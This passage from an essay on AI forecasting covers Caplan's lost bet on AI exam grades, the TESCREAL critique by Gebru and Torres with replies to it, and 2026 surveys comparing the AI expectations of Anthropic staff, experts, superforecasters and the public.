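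Bryan Caplan, the top scorer in Luu's comparison of forecasters, had a good record of doubting bold predictions, but his doubt seems to have misled him about AI. In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on one of his economics exams, he bet that no AI would earn mostly A's on them before 2029. GPT-4 got an A about two months later, and Caplan said he expected to lose. The rule that bold predictions usually fail is a good one, but a forecaster who relies on it is still relying on one big idea.

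### The TESCREAL critique

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object both to these forecasts and to the movements behind them. In a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, they coined the acronym "TESCREAL" for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruists try to do the most good they can with their money and careers, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the far future.

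Gebru and Torres argue that the seven ideologies share members, funders and a dream of utopia through general AI, and that they descend from the eugenics movement. Julian Huxley, for example, popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of Britain's Eugenics Society in 1959. Gebru and Torres say the dream distracts from people whom AI companies harm now, such as badly paid data labellers. In their view, AI optimists and those who predict doom belong together because both treat general AI as the most important thing in history.

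James Hughes, a sociologist and left-wing transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh had already replied to the idea in 2023. They compared it to a conspiracy theory and said it ignored the many transhumanists who favour equality and public health care. The writer Ozy Brennan argued in 2024 that the bundle joins people who disagree about nearly everything that matters. That objection has some force, because the label covers both people who want AI as fast as possible and Yudkowsky, who wants it stopped.

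The history is real, but an idea's origins cannot show whether it is false. They do affect how strongly agreement counts as evidence. If members of seven movements read the same few books and went to the same parties, their shared expectation is closer to one opinion than to seven independent ones.

Gebru and Torres's best argument, which doesn't depend on history, is that engineers normally test a machine against a description of what it is for, and a system meant to do everything has no such description. Gebru and Torres would rather people built systems for defined tasks. Companies can answer that they test general models on thousands of particular tasks and that the models have become very useful, but no list of tests covers every use.

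### What people expect now

The people building AI expect much more of it than the public does. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed US adults and Anthropic staff in August 2026. They found that 91 per cent of the staff and 39 per cent of the public expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but 5 per cent of US workers, expect it to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work.

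The staff may know more, since they use the newest models all day. They also chose to work at an AI company and earn more if it succeeds, and the survey can't separate these explanations. In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong. The groups seem to disagree more about how capable AI will become than about what would follow.

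An outside panel expects slower progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records in forecasting contests. The survey defined general AI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median forecast for its arrival was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

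Those years assume that general AI arrives before 2100, which both groups gave an 80 per cent chance. The experts' overall chance of general AI by 2050 was therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. They gave a 75 per cent chance that it arrives by 2065 if it arrives before 2100, so their overall chance reaches one half in about 2057. The forecasts were also for when most of the panel would agree that general AI exists, which may be later than when it first exists.

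The panel has been raising its forecasts, and progress has outpaced one of them. In April the experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

The same survey asked whether AI would do good.

| Expectation for the next 20 years in the United States | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
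|---|---|---|---|
| AI's overall effect will be positive | 58% | 70% | 42% |
| People will get better at solving problems | 73% | 70% | 49% |
| People will get worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68% | 51% | 67% |

The public's gloom about AI goes beyond doubt about the technology. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52 per cent of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. The experts are more hopeful overall, but both they and the public expect roughly the opposite of what Teilhard did about relationships.
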